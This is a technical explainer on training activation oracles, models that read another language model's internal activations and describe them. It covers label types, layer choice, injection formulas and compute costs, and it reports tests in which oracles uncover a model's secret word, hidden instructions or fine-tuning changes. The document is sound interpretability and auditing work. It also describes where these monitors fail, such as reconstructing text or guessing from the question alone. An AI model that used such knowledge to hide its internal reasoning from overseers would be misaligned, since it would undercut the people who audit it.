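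Even an explainer that uses the activation may only recover nearby text from it. Training it to predict the preceding text directly trains this ability, called text inversion. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles can answer many questions by decoding nearby text and paraphrasing it, because most of their training consists of predicting such text.

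*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) measured how much activations help an oracle predict the surrounding tokens in chains of thought. It compared the oracle with an ordinary language model that received the same tokens as text. In predicting the preceding tokens, the oracle had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.45, and the text-only model 0.20. The text-only model did nearly as well as the oracle in predicting the next tokens, with 0.30 against 0.38. The oracle's advantage was therefore about three times as large for the preceding tokens (author's arithmetic), which makes sense because activations carry traces of earlier text that the text-only model never saw.

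Bauer and colleagues also saw most of the improvement on their tests within the first tenth of training. Karvonen and colleagues still got better results from a million examples than from 400,000, though each later example probably adds much less than the early ones. Bauer and colleagues expect that natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train to reconstruct activations, will eventually be a better first stage than context prediction.

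### Text that the subject wrote

When the text comes from a web page, a person chose the next word, and the subject may have assigned a high probability to a different one. Its activation then reflects a different continuation from the one in the label. If the subject wrote the text, the next word came from the probabilities it computed at that position, so the label is evidence of what the subject was about to do. The source of the text should matter less when the label is the preceding text, because attention carries that text forward no matter who wrote it.

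Bauer and colleagues also argue that it makes sense to train an oracle on text the subject produces, such as the record of an agent at work, because people mostly want to use oracles on that kind of text. They replaced the corpus for context prediction with chains of thought written by the subject and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. The average AObench score over three training runs of 50 million tokens rose from 0.244 to 0.274. They call this gain modest, and it is less than half what they got from replacing the LatentQA dialogues with questions about chains of thought.

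There are reasons to be cautious about the figure. The new corpus differs from the old one in subject matter as well as authorship, and its reasoning texts suit AObench just as the new questions do. A corpus of reasoning by another model would separate the two effects, but Bauer and colleagues report no such run. It's also not quite clear what they replaced, because they describe the original corpus as web text only, whereas the appendix by Karvonen and colleagues has an equal mix of web text and chat logs. The gain of 0.030 can't simply be added to the 0.066 from the new questions, which also come from the subject's chains of thought. Bauer and colleagues point out that the two changes may partly teach the same thing.

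Reading activations at half depth from an 8-billion-parameter subject takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token of web text. Generating a token takes a full pass, or 16 billion FLOPs. On-policy text therefore takes twice the compute of web text if the program saves the activations during generation, and three times the compute if it runs the finished text through the subject again to collect them. The second method lets researchers choose new layers and positions later without generating the text again. The project *oracle lens data* uses this method, with spans of 1 to 32 tokens from the part of each conversation that the model wrote.

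The number of examples taken from each text matters more than this factor of two or three. Bauer and colleagues give no cost for their corpus, so the table below assumes 600,000 examples and texts of 500 tokens each.

| Examples per text | Tokens to generate | Compute, 8B subject | Compute, 70B subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| 10 | 30 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |

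Training an 8-billion-parameter explainer on 65 million tokens takes roughly 2 to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so generating a fresh text for every example would take more compute than the training. With ten examples per text, generation adds about a fifth to the training compute (author's arithmetic throughout). The difference in running time is larger than the difference in FLOPs, because a model can read all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to write them one after another, and the processor stays busy only if the model generates many texts at once. On-policy text, like the questions about chains of thought, also has to be generated again for every subject.

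### Labels from experiments on the subject

Text that the subject wrote shows what it did, but researchers have to experiment on the subject to find out which part of its computation was responsible. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of such experiments as labels. They studied a subject's internals with three standard methods, put the results into sentences, and trained explainers to predict the sentences.

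One of the methods describes features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, each active on only a few kinds of input. The explainer receives a direction v and has to describe the inputs that activate it. The label comes from a search over candidate descriptions. For each candidate E, a language model that acts as a simulator reads a number of texts and predicts how active the direction would be at every token if E were correct. The winner is the description whose predictions best match the measured values:

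$$E^{*} = \arg\max_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{corr}_t\bigl(\langle h_t(x), v\rangle,\ \hat a_t(x, E)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here h is the subject's residual stream at token t of text x, the angle brackets denote a dot product, and â is the simulator's prediction. Running the subject is a small part of the work, because the same set of passes over a corpus can be used for every feature. Most of the money is spent on the language models that write and check the descriptions.

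Li and colleagues downloaded finished feature descriptions for free from Neuronpedia, a public website. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1,000 in API fees for about 45,000 descriptions that passed their quality filter. That is just over 2 cents each, close to the estimated 3 cents for a LatentQA question. Fairly few descriptions are enough. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of those available, Li and colleagues reached 71% to 89% of the scores they got with all of them. Across the 31 layers that had descriptions, this comes to about 32,000 labels, or $700 at the price Karvonen and colleagues paid (author's arithmetic).

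The labels are often wrong. Li and colleagues looked at 100 answers that an automatic judge had scored zero and blamed the explainer for only about 27. In about 44 cases, the stored description was vague or mistaken. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its stored description was about technical terms in computing. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

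Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the output. Making one label requires two sentences that differ in one fact, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by the same list of possible answers.

1. It runs the subject on the Paris sentence and records the answer, France.
2. It runs the subject on the Rome sentence and saves the activations at one token position, say "Rome", over a block of eight or nine layers. It averages them into a single vector.
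3. It runs the Paris sentence again, but puts this vector in place of the activations at the matching position in all layers of the block, and records the new answer.
4. It writes the label from a template. If the answer is now Italy, the label is that the output would change to Italy. Otherwise, it is that the output would remain France.

The explainer receives the vector, the position, the layers and the Paris sentence, and has to produce the label.

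This takes three passes. Every activation explainer needs one pass to obtain its input, which here is the second, so the label adds two more. A context-prediction label adds none, because the answer is already in the text. However, many patches can share the first two passes. With 30 tokens and four blocks of layers, a pair of sentences allows 120 patches, which take 122 passes in total, or about one per label (author's arithmetic).

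| Type of label | Passes to obtain the activation | Extra passes for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction on web text | 1, shared by all examples from the text | 0 |
| Yes/no question from a dataset | 1 | 0 |
| Activation patching, one patch per pair | 1 | 2 |
| Activation patching, 120 patches per pair | 1, shared | about 1 each |
| Input ablation | none | 2 |

Discarding patches further increases the compute needed per label. Most patches leave the output unchanged, so an explainer could do well by always predicting no change. Li and colleagues tried all positions and blocks, then discarded examples until changed and unchanged outputs were roughly balanced. They don't report what fraction they kept, but if it was one in four, each label in the final set took four patched forward passes.

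In absolute terms, the compute needed is still small because the sentences are short. Three passes over 30 tokens take 1.4 trillion FLOPs in an 8-billion-parameter model, less than that model uses to write 100 tokens. A million such labels would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Compute grows in proportion to both the size of the subject and the length of the prompt, so patching a 2,000-token chain of thought would take almost 70 times as much per label (author's arithmetic).

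Each label records a real effect of an activation, but an explainer can learn to predict the label while making little use of the activation. On Qwen3-8B, the trained explainer predicted 64% of the labels exactly, compared with 5% for the untrained model. When Li and colleagues trained it without the activation, it still predicted 60%. The sentence, the list of answers and the position apparently provide most of the information needed to predict the label.

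The third method, input ablation, removes part of the prompt without changing the activations. Li and colleagues added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, ran the subject with and without the hint, and trained the explainer to predict whether and how the answer would differ. Each label takes two passes. The explainer receives no activations and learns to predict the subject's behaviour from the prompt. Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely acknowledged that a hint would change its answer and got 9% of the labels exactly right. After training, it got 83% exactly right.

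Li and colleagues also had to adapt the hints to each subject, using different wordings to get enough examples of both outcomes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". Even so, hints changed the answer in 37% of Llama's training examples and 67% of Qwen's (author's arithmetic). A new subject therefore requires new passes and perhaps a new hint design. The choice of explainer for a larger subject also depends partly on whether a model learns such labels better about itself than about another model.

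Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each type of label, so their results don't show whether these labels would improve a general-purpose oracle. The closest evidence comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who turned their 45,000 feature descriptions into 180,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a feature is related to stadiums. They also trained the oracle to reproduce the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The oracle became much better at describing features and somewhat better at a few classification tests, but its scores on the auditing tests barely rose and in some cases fell slightly. Karvonen and colleagues left these labels out of the final mixture.

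## Choosing which activations to read and where to inject them

Researchers choose which layer of the subject to read activations from (the read layer), which layer of the explainer to inject them into (the write layer), and which token positions to read. They also decide whether to replace the placeholder's vector with the activation or add the two, and how long the injected vector should be. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A short vector can have little effect compared with everything else that the layers add to the residual stream.

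Most of these settings have little effect on the cost of a single training run, but finding good values is expensive because researchers usually have to train a new explainer for each value they test.

### Twenty-five explainers for one subject

Pan and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each combination of five read layers and five write layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and tested them all on questions about the 500 new controls. Lower values are better.

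| Write layer | Read layer 0 | Read layer 7 | Read layer 15 | Read layer 22 | Read layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | **1.013** | 1.039 | 1.067 |
| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

Pan and colleagues call these values perplexity in the caption, but they are almost certainly losses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1.013 would mean that the explainer typically gives the correct token a probability of about 99%, which is far too high for freely worded answers. A loss of 1.013 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.75 and a typical probability of 36% (author's arithmetic). It is also close to the loss of about 1.0 in their plots for an explainer with the same settings, and in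 the text they say they are comparing test loss.

They chose read layer 15 and write layer 0 for all their experiments. They reason that the middle layers have the richest representations of meaning, and that early injection gives the explainer the most layers to process the vector. The grid supports both points. Reading from layer 15 instead of layer 0 lowers the loss by 0.152 when the write layer is 0, which is more than they gained by quadrupling the number of dialogues. Moving the write layer from 0 to 30 raises the loss by 0.256 when the read layer is 15.

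The choice between write layers 0 and 7 is much less clear. The difference is 0.004, and each cell comes from a single run, so another random seed might reverse the order. For activations from layer 7, writing at layer 7 is better than writing at layer 0 by 0.09. The grid also lacks an explainer trained without activations, whose loss would show how much of the performance in the worst cells comes from guessing from the question.

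Reading and injecting at the same layer matters more when the injection is late. For write layers 15, 22 and 30, the best read layer is the same layer, though in two of the three cases the margin is less than 0.01. An explainer that receives the vector at layer 30 has almost no layers left to convert it from another layer's format.

The grid also helps to interpret a result from *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains explainers to describe the directions found by sparse autoencoders and injects each direction at the layer it came from. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 48% of the descriptions agreed with the stored ones for layer 16, but only 25% for layer 53, as scored by a judging model. In the 4-billion-parameter version, agreement fell from 33% at layer 9 to 11% at layer 29. Because the read and write layers change together, either could be responsible. The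 grid shows a similar pattern where the two layers match, with the lowest loss at layer 7 and steadily higher loss after that. Reading from a late layer but injecting at an early one raises the loss by only about 0.05, so late injection is probably the larger problem.

The grid took 25 training runs, each on up to four A100 GPUs. Nine runs would have been enough here, five to compare read layers with write layer 0 and four more to compare write layers for the best read layer. For a subject model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, at the 90 GPU-hours per run that Karvonen and colleagues report, the full grid would take 2,250 GPU-hours and the shorter search 810. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the full grid would cost $6,750 and the shorter search $2,430 (author's arithmetic).

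An explainer can work on layers it wasn't trained on. Pan and colleagues trained theirs only on layer 15, but it averaged 70% accuracy on facts about a named subject across the first 15 layers. Trying other read layers on a trained explainer is therefore a quick first test, although it favours layers close to the one used in training.

### Adding a vector of matching length

Replacement, as in LatentQA, discards the placeholder's own vector. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to it:

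$$h' = h + |h| \cdot \frac{v}{|v|}$$

Here h is the explainer's residual stream at the placeholder, v is the subject's activation, and the vertical bars denote the norm. Dividing v by its norm gives it length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by |h| then makes it as long as h. The sum h′ continues through the remaining layers.

Suppose that h is (3, 4) and v is (−80, 60). Their norms are 5 and 100.

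1. Dividing v by 100 gives (−0.8, 0.6).
2. Multiplying by 5 gives (−4, 3).
3. Adding h gives h′ = (−1, 7), whose norm is about 7.1.

Plain replacement would have put (−80, 60) into a stream where vectors have a length of about 5. With the formula, a v ten times as long would give the same result.

This lets one oracle accept vectors from different sources. Activations from different layers vary widely in length, as do differences between two models' activations and sparse autoencoder directions. Karvonen and colleagues could feed their oracle such differences without training it on them or adjusting the scale. However, the formula discards any information in a vector's length. If two models barely differ at some position, it scales the tiny difference up to full size, and the explainer's input no longer shows how small the difference was.

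### Why Karvonen and colleagues gave up replacement

With replacement, the first method tried, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew out of control during training. For writes after layer 0, the vectors had grown 20-fold by the time they reached the write layer. For writes after layer 1, the growth was 100,000-fold, and it occurred in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

Karvonen and colleagues don't explain the growth, but it may happen because the loss hardly limits the length of a vector that the program is about to overwrite. If the program also scales the new vector to the length of the old one, the explainer can even strengthen the signal by making the old one longer. With addition, a longer h lengthens both parts of the sum equally, so the signal gets no stronger relative to h. Extreme length does harm because later layers only add to the residual stream, and an addition of ordinary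 size hardly changes a vector 100,000 times as long.

Based on the same experiments, they chose a different write layer from LatentQA's. They count layers from zero and inject into a layer's output, so "after layer 1" means after the second layer has run. For Llama-3.3-70B, writing after layer 1 gave about 10% lower training loss than writing after layer 0. Performance on three evaluation tasks was 1% to 11% worse with layer 0, and the gap was largest on a task in which the oracle must recover an instruction hidden in encoded text. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the training loss showed no significant difference, and they did not run the evaluation tasks.

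They had expected LoRA to integrate the vector more easily at a point further from the embeddings. Bauer and colleagues suggest a more specific reason: the residual stream changes direction sharply in the first layer and only gradually afterwards. A vector injected after the second layer would therefore be added to a stream already in roughly the format of later layers. The LatentQA grid doesn't contradict this, because it has no write layer between 0 and 7.

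The layers just after the injection point probably do much of the conversion. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that could no longer name a particular concept after further training. Removing the LoRA changes from some of the middle layers partly restored their ability to name it. Removing them from the early layers did not help, which suggests that these layers are needed to read activations at all or to put answers into the right form.

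### Replacement with a fixed scale

Replacement can work if the program also fixes the length of the injected vector. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues normalise the activation, multiply it by a constant and replace the vector at layer 0 with the result. This oracle recovered 35% of the facts about invented people, compared with about 14% for the open models. This gap can't be attributed to the injection method, because they also trained all of Haiku's weights instead of using LoRA, read from only one layer and used a different subject.

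Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do much the same in their natural language autoencoders, replacing a token's embedding with αv/|v|. In their open models, α is much larger than the norm of a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the layers that can read it. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle turns a vector of length 100 by about 3 degrees, but turns a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees (author's arithmetic).

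To choose α, they train the explainer twice for each candidate value, once with correct labels and once with randomly reassigned ones, and compare the final losses:

$$G(\alpha) = L_{\text{random}}(\alpha) - L_{\text{correct}}(\alpha)$$

With random labels, the explainer can still learn what the labels usually look like, but nothing about how they relate to the activations. The gap G therefore measures how much the activations help, and the best α is the one with the largest gap. (The printed formula has the two losses in the opposite order, but the paper's description makes the intention clear.) Testing five values of α takes ten short training runs (author's arithmetic). According to the paper, the measure is imperfect because a very long vector can shift the loss considerably before training starts.

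They also give a rule for choosing α without the search, which is to use about the 75th percentile of activation norms at the read layer. If three quarters of the activations in a large corpus have norms below 80, α would be 80. The explainer is quite sensitive to α. In informal experiments, they got slightly better results by passing the activation through a trainable linear map with an offset before injecting it, and they weakly recommend this.

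### Whether addition is better

Bauer and colleagues report that every run in which they injected activations in this way into Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than the norm-matched formula, but they did not test this formally. The autoencoder method also writes at the embedding, while the formula writes after the second layer. This difference or a poor choice of α could explain the result.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares several explainers on single activations from Qwen3-4B, and its results favour replacement. LatentQA, which uses replacement, scored 0.327 on BERTScore, a measure of how close an answer is in meaning to the reference. The Activation Oracle scored 0.234. Both injected at layer 1. Nearly all of the difference came from questions about facts, where LatentQA scored 0.349 and the oracle 0.158, while the oracle was slightly ahead on classification. The original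 recipes also differ in learning rate and LoRA rank, so this isn't a clean test of the injection method.

No published experiment compares injection methods with the same write layer, scale and training settings. Norm-matched addition is still the safer choice for most projects because it has no constant to tune for each subject and avoids the growth that Karvonen and colleagues saw.

### Stronger injection

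The formula makes the activation as long as the placeholder's vector, but the two need not have equal weight. With a strength factor c, it becomes

$$h' = h + c\,|h| \cdot \frac{v}{|v|}$$

In the example above, c = 2 gives (3, 4) + (−8, 6) = (−5, 10). Each block of a current transformer first rescales its input, so the activation's share of the sum matters a lot. If h and v are at right angles, v accounts for half of the sum's squared length when c = 1 and four fifths when c = 2 (author's arithmetic).

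Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength as the last step of their recipe. The average AObench score rose only slightly, but their hallucination score, where higher means fewer invented details, rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models give too little weight to a single placeholder because the meaning of a text is usually spread over many tokens, and that a stronger injection makes up for this.

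Meng and colleagues use a similar factor, but they add the same direction at every position in a stretch of the prompt and scale it by the average norm over that stretch. Their explainer therefore receives the same vector several times, as in SelfIE.

### A read layer past the middle

Most groups read activations from layers between 50% and 75% of the subject model's depth. Karvonen and colleagues take each training example from one of three layers, at 25%, 50% or 75% depth. This needs no extra context because each example still uses only one layer. The resulting oracle did about equally well on new classification tasks at all three depths. It also worked on layers at 33% and 66%, which were not used in training. It did much worse at 0% and 10%, partly because those layers lie outside its training range and partly because they probably hold less of the relevant information.

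The secret-keeping tests were more sensitive to the choice of layer. Performance on all three fell when Karvonen and colleagues read activations at 75% depth instead of 50%. A researcher who chose a layer by classification accuracy alone would have missed the drop.

In 2026, Bauer and colleagues tested the layers of Qwen3-8B at finer intervals and found that the best single layer was layer 22, at 62% depth. It scored 0.025 higher on AObench than layer 18, the midpoint. Feeding the oracle activations from five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, raised the score by about 0.05, most noticeably on tasks that compare two models. Each run used 50 million training tokens. If that budget includes placeholders, the five-layer oracle did better despite training on fewer examples.

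This need not conflict with the earlier results. The LatentQA grid has no layers between 15, just under half of Llama's depth, and 22, at about 70%, so it couldn't have found an optimum in between. Bauer and colleagues caution that the best depth may also depend on the subject and the task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a comparison of several explainers, avoids the problem by choosing the read layer for each method on a separate validation set.

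### One position or many

An activation at one position may not contain what the question is about. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when they supplied only the last activation and 2.10 when they supplied the last 50. With about 20 activations, the oracle scored as well as Qwen did when Qwen was given the full text, and with 50 it scored better. Hallucinations fell roughly linearly as they supplied more positions, though they give no slope. Whether the positions were adjacent or picked at random made no significant difference.

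Karvonen and colleagues likewise got better results from the whole prompt than from one well-chosen position on every test except the game in which a model hints at a secret word. In that game, an oracle trained only on LatentQA identified 4.4% of the words from the full prompt, but 21.6% from the single activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Extra activations can evidently make the explainer less accurate when one position has most of the information. On the test of whether a model had learned the user's gender, reading the last ten positions raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.5%.

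That one position is hard to find without known answers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that explanations named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model, so reading a single position at random will usually miss it. Choosing positions near the interesting text doesn't necessarily help. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the positions that revealed most about a model's fine-tuning came before the user's prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used the first ten tokens for a similar reason when they compared fine-tuned models with their originals.

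Supplying more positions also makes text inversion easier, so part of any gain in accuracy may come from reconstructing the prompt.

### What extra layers and positions cost

Each injected vector usually takes up one placeholder in the explainer's prompt. With P positions, L layers and Q tokens for the question and answer, the length of the explainer's context is

$$T = P \times L + Q$$

For short contexts, the compute for each training example grows almost in proportion to T. The table assumes 40 tokens for the question and answer.

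| Positions | One layer | Five layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 tokens | 45 tokens | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 60 tokens | 140 tokens | 2.3 times |
| 50 | 90 tokens | 290 tokens | 3.2 times |
| 500 | 540 tokens | 2,540 tokens | 4.7 times |

Reading five layers therefore adds little to the length for a single position, but more than triples it for 50 positions (author's arithmetic). The subject's compute rises much less, because a single forward pass, stopped at the deepest layer needed, produces all the activations. Reading layers 21 to 25 of Qwen3-8B takes about 70% of the compute of a full pass, compared with half for layer 18.

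Bauer and colleagues note that the longer context from extra layers can increase training time and that a single layer at about 65% depth gives most of the benefit. They don't compare extra layers with extra positions at equal context length, so their results don't show whether it is better to fill 100 placeholders with 100 positions from one layer or 20 positions from each of five.

Spreading one activation over more placeholders doesn't seem to help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a small trained network to convert each activation into several vectors for the explainer's prompt. The validation loss was 1.683 with 8 vectors, 1.688 with 64, and 1.741 with 128. A longer prompt is worthwhile when it adds activations that the prompt doesn't already include.

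### Starting values and warning signs

For a new subject of ordinary design, the results above suggest the following starting values.

| Choice | Starting value | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Read layer | One layer at 60% to 65% depth | Good classification, but poor results on hidden information |
| Write layer | After the second layer | Loss barely better than with random labels |
| Injection | Norm-matched addition | Placeholder norms that keep growing during training |
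| Strength | c = 2, with c = 1 for comparison | Answers that hardly depend on the activation |
| Positions in training | A mixture of single positions and runs of up to 50 | Failure whenever the number or place of the positions changes |
| Positions in use | At least 20, plus single positions where a secret is likely | Invented details that disappear when more positions are added |

The random-label comparison that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to choose the scale works equally well for choosing the write layer. A short run is often enough, because most of the improvement comes early in training. Recording the placeholder norms adds almost no overhead and shows a problem that may not be visible in the loss.

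Another quick check is to swap activations by asking the same question about two unrelated texts, such as a recipe and a proof. If the answers are nearly the same, the explainer is answering from the question alone. The injection may be too weak or too late, or the training labels may be at fault, since unanswerable questions teach an explainer to guess from the question. A short run with a higher c or a different write layer can separate these causes. If the answers still don't differ between the texts, the labels are the more likely problem.

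## Running a training step and counting its compute

Once researchers have chosen the labels, layers and positions, training repeats one short procedure tens of thousands of times. Karvonen and colleagues finished a training run on Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. By the estimate below, the arithmetic in that run would take about an hour at the processor's full speed.

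### The step in order

A batch is the group of examples that the program processes between two updates of the weights. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It switches the LoRA matrices off and runs the subject on the source texts. After the read layer, it copies the residual stream at the chosen positions.
2. It writes the explainer's input for each example: the layer number, one placeholder per copied vector, the question and the correct answer.
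3. It switches the LoRA matrices on and runs the explainer on this input, injecting the copied vectors at the write layer. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token at each position.
4. It computes the loss from the answer tokens.
5. It runs the backward pass through the explainer to get the gradient, which states how fast the loss changes with each LoRA weight.
6. It moves the LoRA weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the distance.

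In the sentence about the cancelled ferry, the activation at "winds" is the input and the six preceding tokens are the target. The explainer's input contains one placeholder, the request for six tokens, and the six tokens. A single pass predicts all six because each position attends only to earlier ones and the correct tokens are already in the input.

The loss is the cross-entropy given earlier for context prediction, usually averaged over all the answer tokens in the batch. Pan and colleagues train on the same loss. It leaves out the placeholders and the question because the user will supply those, so learning to predict them wouldn't help the explainer.

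Tokens excluded from the loss still pass through every layer, so a yes/no example might process 40 tokens to train on one. Averaging the loss also gives every answer token equal weight. If context-prediction targets run from 1 to 50 tokens, a one-word answer in a mixed batch counts for about a twenty-fifth as much as a target of average length (author's arithmetic).

### Where the gradients stop

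The program treats the copied vectors as constants, so the backward pass ends where they enter the explainer. Sample code in the Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability* runs the model being explained in a mode that records nothing for a backward pass, and detaches each copied vector from the computation that produced it. Either step would be enough. Recording nothing also saves memory, since the program can discard a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them.

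The subject has to stay fixed because it is the model the explainer should describe. If gradients reached its weights, training could lower the loss by changing the subject so that its activations encoded the answers explicitly. The explainer would then describe the altered model, which nobody uses, instead of the original.

Pan and colleagues let the gradients through to steer the subject. They keep the trained explainer fixed, choose an answer they want it to give, such as that the model speaks like a pirate, and compute the loss for that answer. The backward pass runs through the explainer and the activations into a rank-8 LoRA in the subject's layers up to the read layer. Updating this LoRA changes the subject until the explainer's answer matches the chosen one. After such training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every reply. In another experiment, they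 steered the model to be unbiased and measured the gap in log-likelihood between sentences with a stereotype and nearly identical ones without it. The average gap fell from 4.05 to 3.70.

Steering also roughly doubles the subject's compute per step (author's arithmetic), because a backward pass through frozen layers takes about as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

### One set of weights in two roles

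The explainer starts as a copy of the subject, but with LoRA the program needs to hold only one copy in memory. Each adapted matrix computes

$$y = Wx + s\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

where W is the original matrix, A and B are the trained pair, r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the pair's effect. The switch s is 1 for the explainer and 0 for the subject. Training never changes W, so setting s to 0 restores the original model exactly, however far the training has gone. Karvonen and colleagues do this in every step. If the program left the LoRA on during the subject pass, the activations would drift with each update, and the explainer would be learning to read itself.

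At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, so sharing the weights saves that much of the 80 GB on an H100 (author's arithmetic). The adapter can also be switched off and on after training. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, tells users of an oracle to collect activations from the base model with the adapter disabled, then generate the answer with it active. To audit a subject that is itself a LoRA fine-tune of the base model, a program can load both adapters and switch between them.

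Full fine-tuning overwrites W, so the program has to keep a second, frozen copy of the subject or work from stored activations. The update also takes far more memory, because AdamW, the update rule Karvonen and colleagues use, keeps two running averages for each trained weight. Their LoRA has about 175 million weights on Qwen3-8B, around 2% of the model. If each trained weight takes 16 bytes for its value, gradient and two averages, the LoRA needs 2.8 GB. Training all 8 billion weights would need 128 GB, more than one H100 holds (author's arithmetic, from the model's published dimensions).

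### Compute per example

By the rule of thumb, a forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and a full backward pass takes 4. With LoRA, the program skips the half of the backward pass that would update the original matrices, which leaves 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, compared with 6 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA matrices take the full 6, but at rank 64 they are small enough to add only about 3%.

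Let N be the number of parameters, L the number of layers, and k the number of layers that the subject runs. T_s is the number of tokens in the source text and T_e the number in the explainer's input, including the answer. One example then takes

$$C = 2N\,\frac{k}{L}\,T_s + c\,N\,T_e$$

with c = 4 for LoRA and c = 6 for full fine-tuning. For 8 billion parameters, 100 tokens of source text read at half depth and 65 tokens of explainer input, the subject takes 0.8 trillion FLOPs and a LoRA explainer 2.1 trillion. These formulas are the author's own, built on the common rule of thumb. They assume layers of equal size and leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

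### Stopping the subject pass early

An activation at layer k depends only on layers up to k, so a program can stop the forward pass once it has copied the activation. Later tokens don't affect activations at earlier positions, so the source text can also end at the last chosen position. For example, if the target is the text after "winds", the subject model doesn't need to process that text.

Stopping the pass early takes extra code. Programs usually copy activations with a hook, a small function that is attached to a layer and runs whenever the layer does. An ordinary hook copies the vector and lets the pass continue to the end. A thread on the forum of the PyTorch software library, *"Break" the forward function using hook*, suggests raising an error inside the hook and catching it outside the model, which ends the pass at that point. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide to a library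 for studying models' internals, recommends a built-in stop command when only intermediate activations are needed.

Karvonen and colleagues report that they switch the LoRA off for the subject pass, but not whether they stop the pass at the read layer. Even if they do, mixing read layers limits how much compute this saves. The three depths, 25%, 50% and 75%, average 50%, but a batch goes through the model together, so it has to run to the deepest layer that any of its examples needs. With 16 examples and random assignment, only about one batch in 660 has no example from 75% depth (author's arithmetic). Batching examples by read layer would bring the average back towards 50%.

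The explainer has to run through all its layers because the loss is computed from the answer, which comes out of the last layer. The backward pass has to continue below the write layer because the layers there also have LoRA matrices to update.

### Memory and gradient checkpointing

The backward pass needs intermediate results from each layer of the forward pass to compute gradients, so the explainer, unlike the subject, has to store them. When training with 16-bit numbers, they typically take up around 30 bytes per token and layer for each unit of the model's width (the number of entries in its activations). For a width of 4,096 and 36 layers, that is about 4.4 MB per token. A batch of 16 examples with 65 tokens each then takes up 4.6 GB, which fits easily beside the weights. If each example contains 50 positions from five layers, and therefore about 290 tokens, the batch takes up about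 20 GB (author's arithmetic).

The longest examples determine how much memory a run needs. To lower peak memory use, *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* removed about 5,000 LatentQA examples with more than 96 tokens in the input or the answer. This is simple, but it removes the examples with the most activations and the longest answers.

Gradient checkpointing saves only the vectors that enter each layer and discards the other intermediate results. During the backward pass, it runs each layer forward again to restore them. Memory for intermediate results falls to roughly a fifteenth under the same assumption, plus the working space for one layer. The second forward pass through the explainer adds 2·N·T_e FLOPs. This raises the explainer's compute by half with LoRA, from 4 to 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, and by a third with full fine-tuning, from 6 to 8. Checkpointing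 is better left off for short examples on an 80 GB processor.

### A million examples on 8 billion parameters

The estimate below assumes that the explainer processes all 65 million of the run's training tokens, or 65 per example. It also assumes that each source text is 100 tokens long, because Karvonen and colleagues do not give the length.

| Part of the run | FLOPs for a million examples |
|---|---|
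| Subject, stopped at 50% depth | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Subject, stopped at 75% depth | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Subject, complete pass | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Explainer with LoRA | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Explainer with full fine-tuning | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Extra for gradient checkpointing | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

A LoRA run with the subject stopped at 75% depth takes 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The total ranges from 2.9 to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, depending on how early the subject stops and whether the program uses checkpointing.

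An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ in 10 hours. The run therefore used about 9% of the processor's capacity, with a range of 8% to 13% (author's arithmetic, assuming this peak speed). Well-tuned training of large models often reaches 40%. At that rate, the same run would have taken 2.3 hours.

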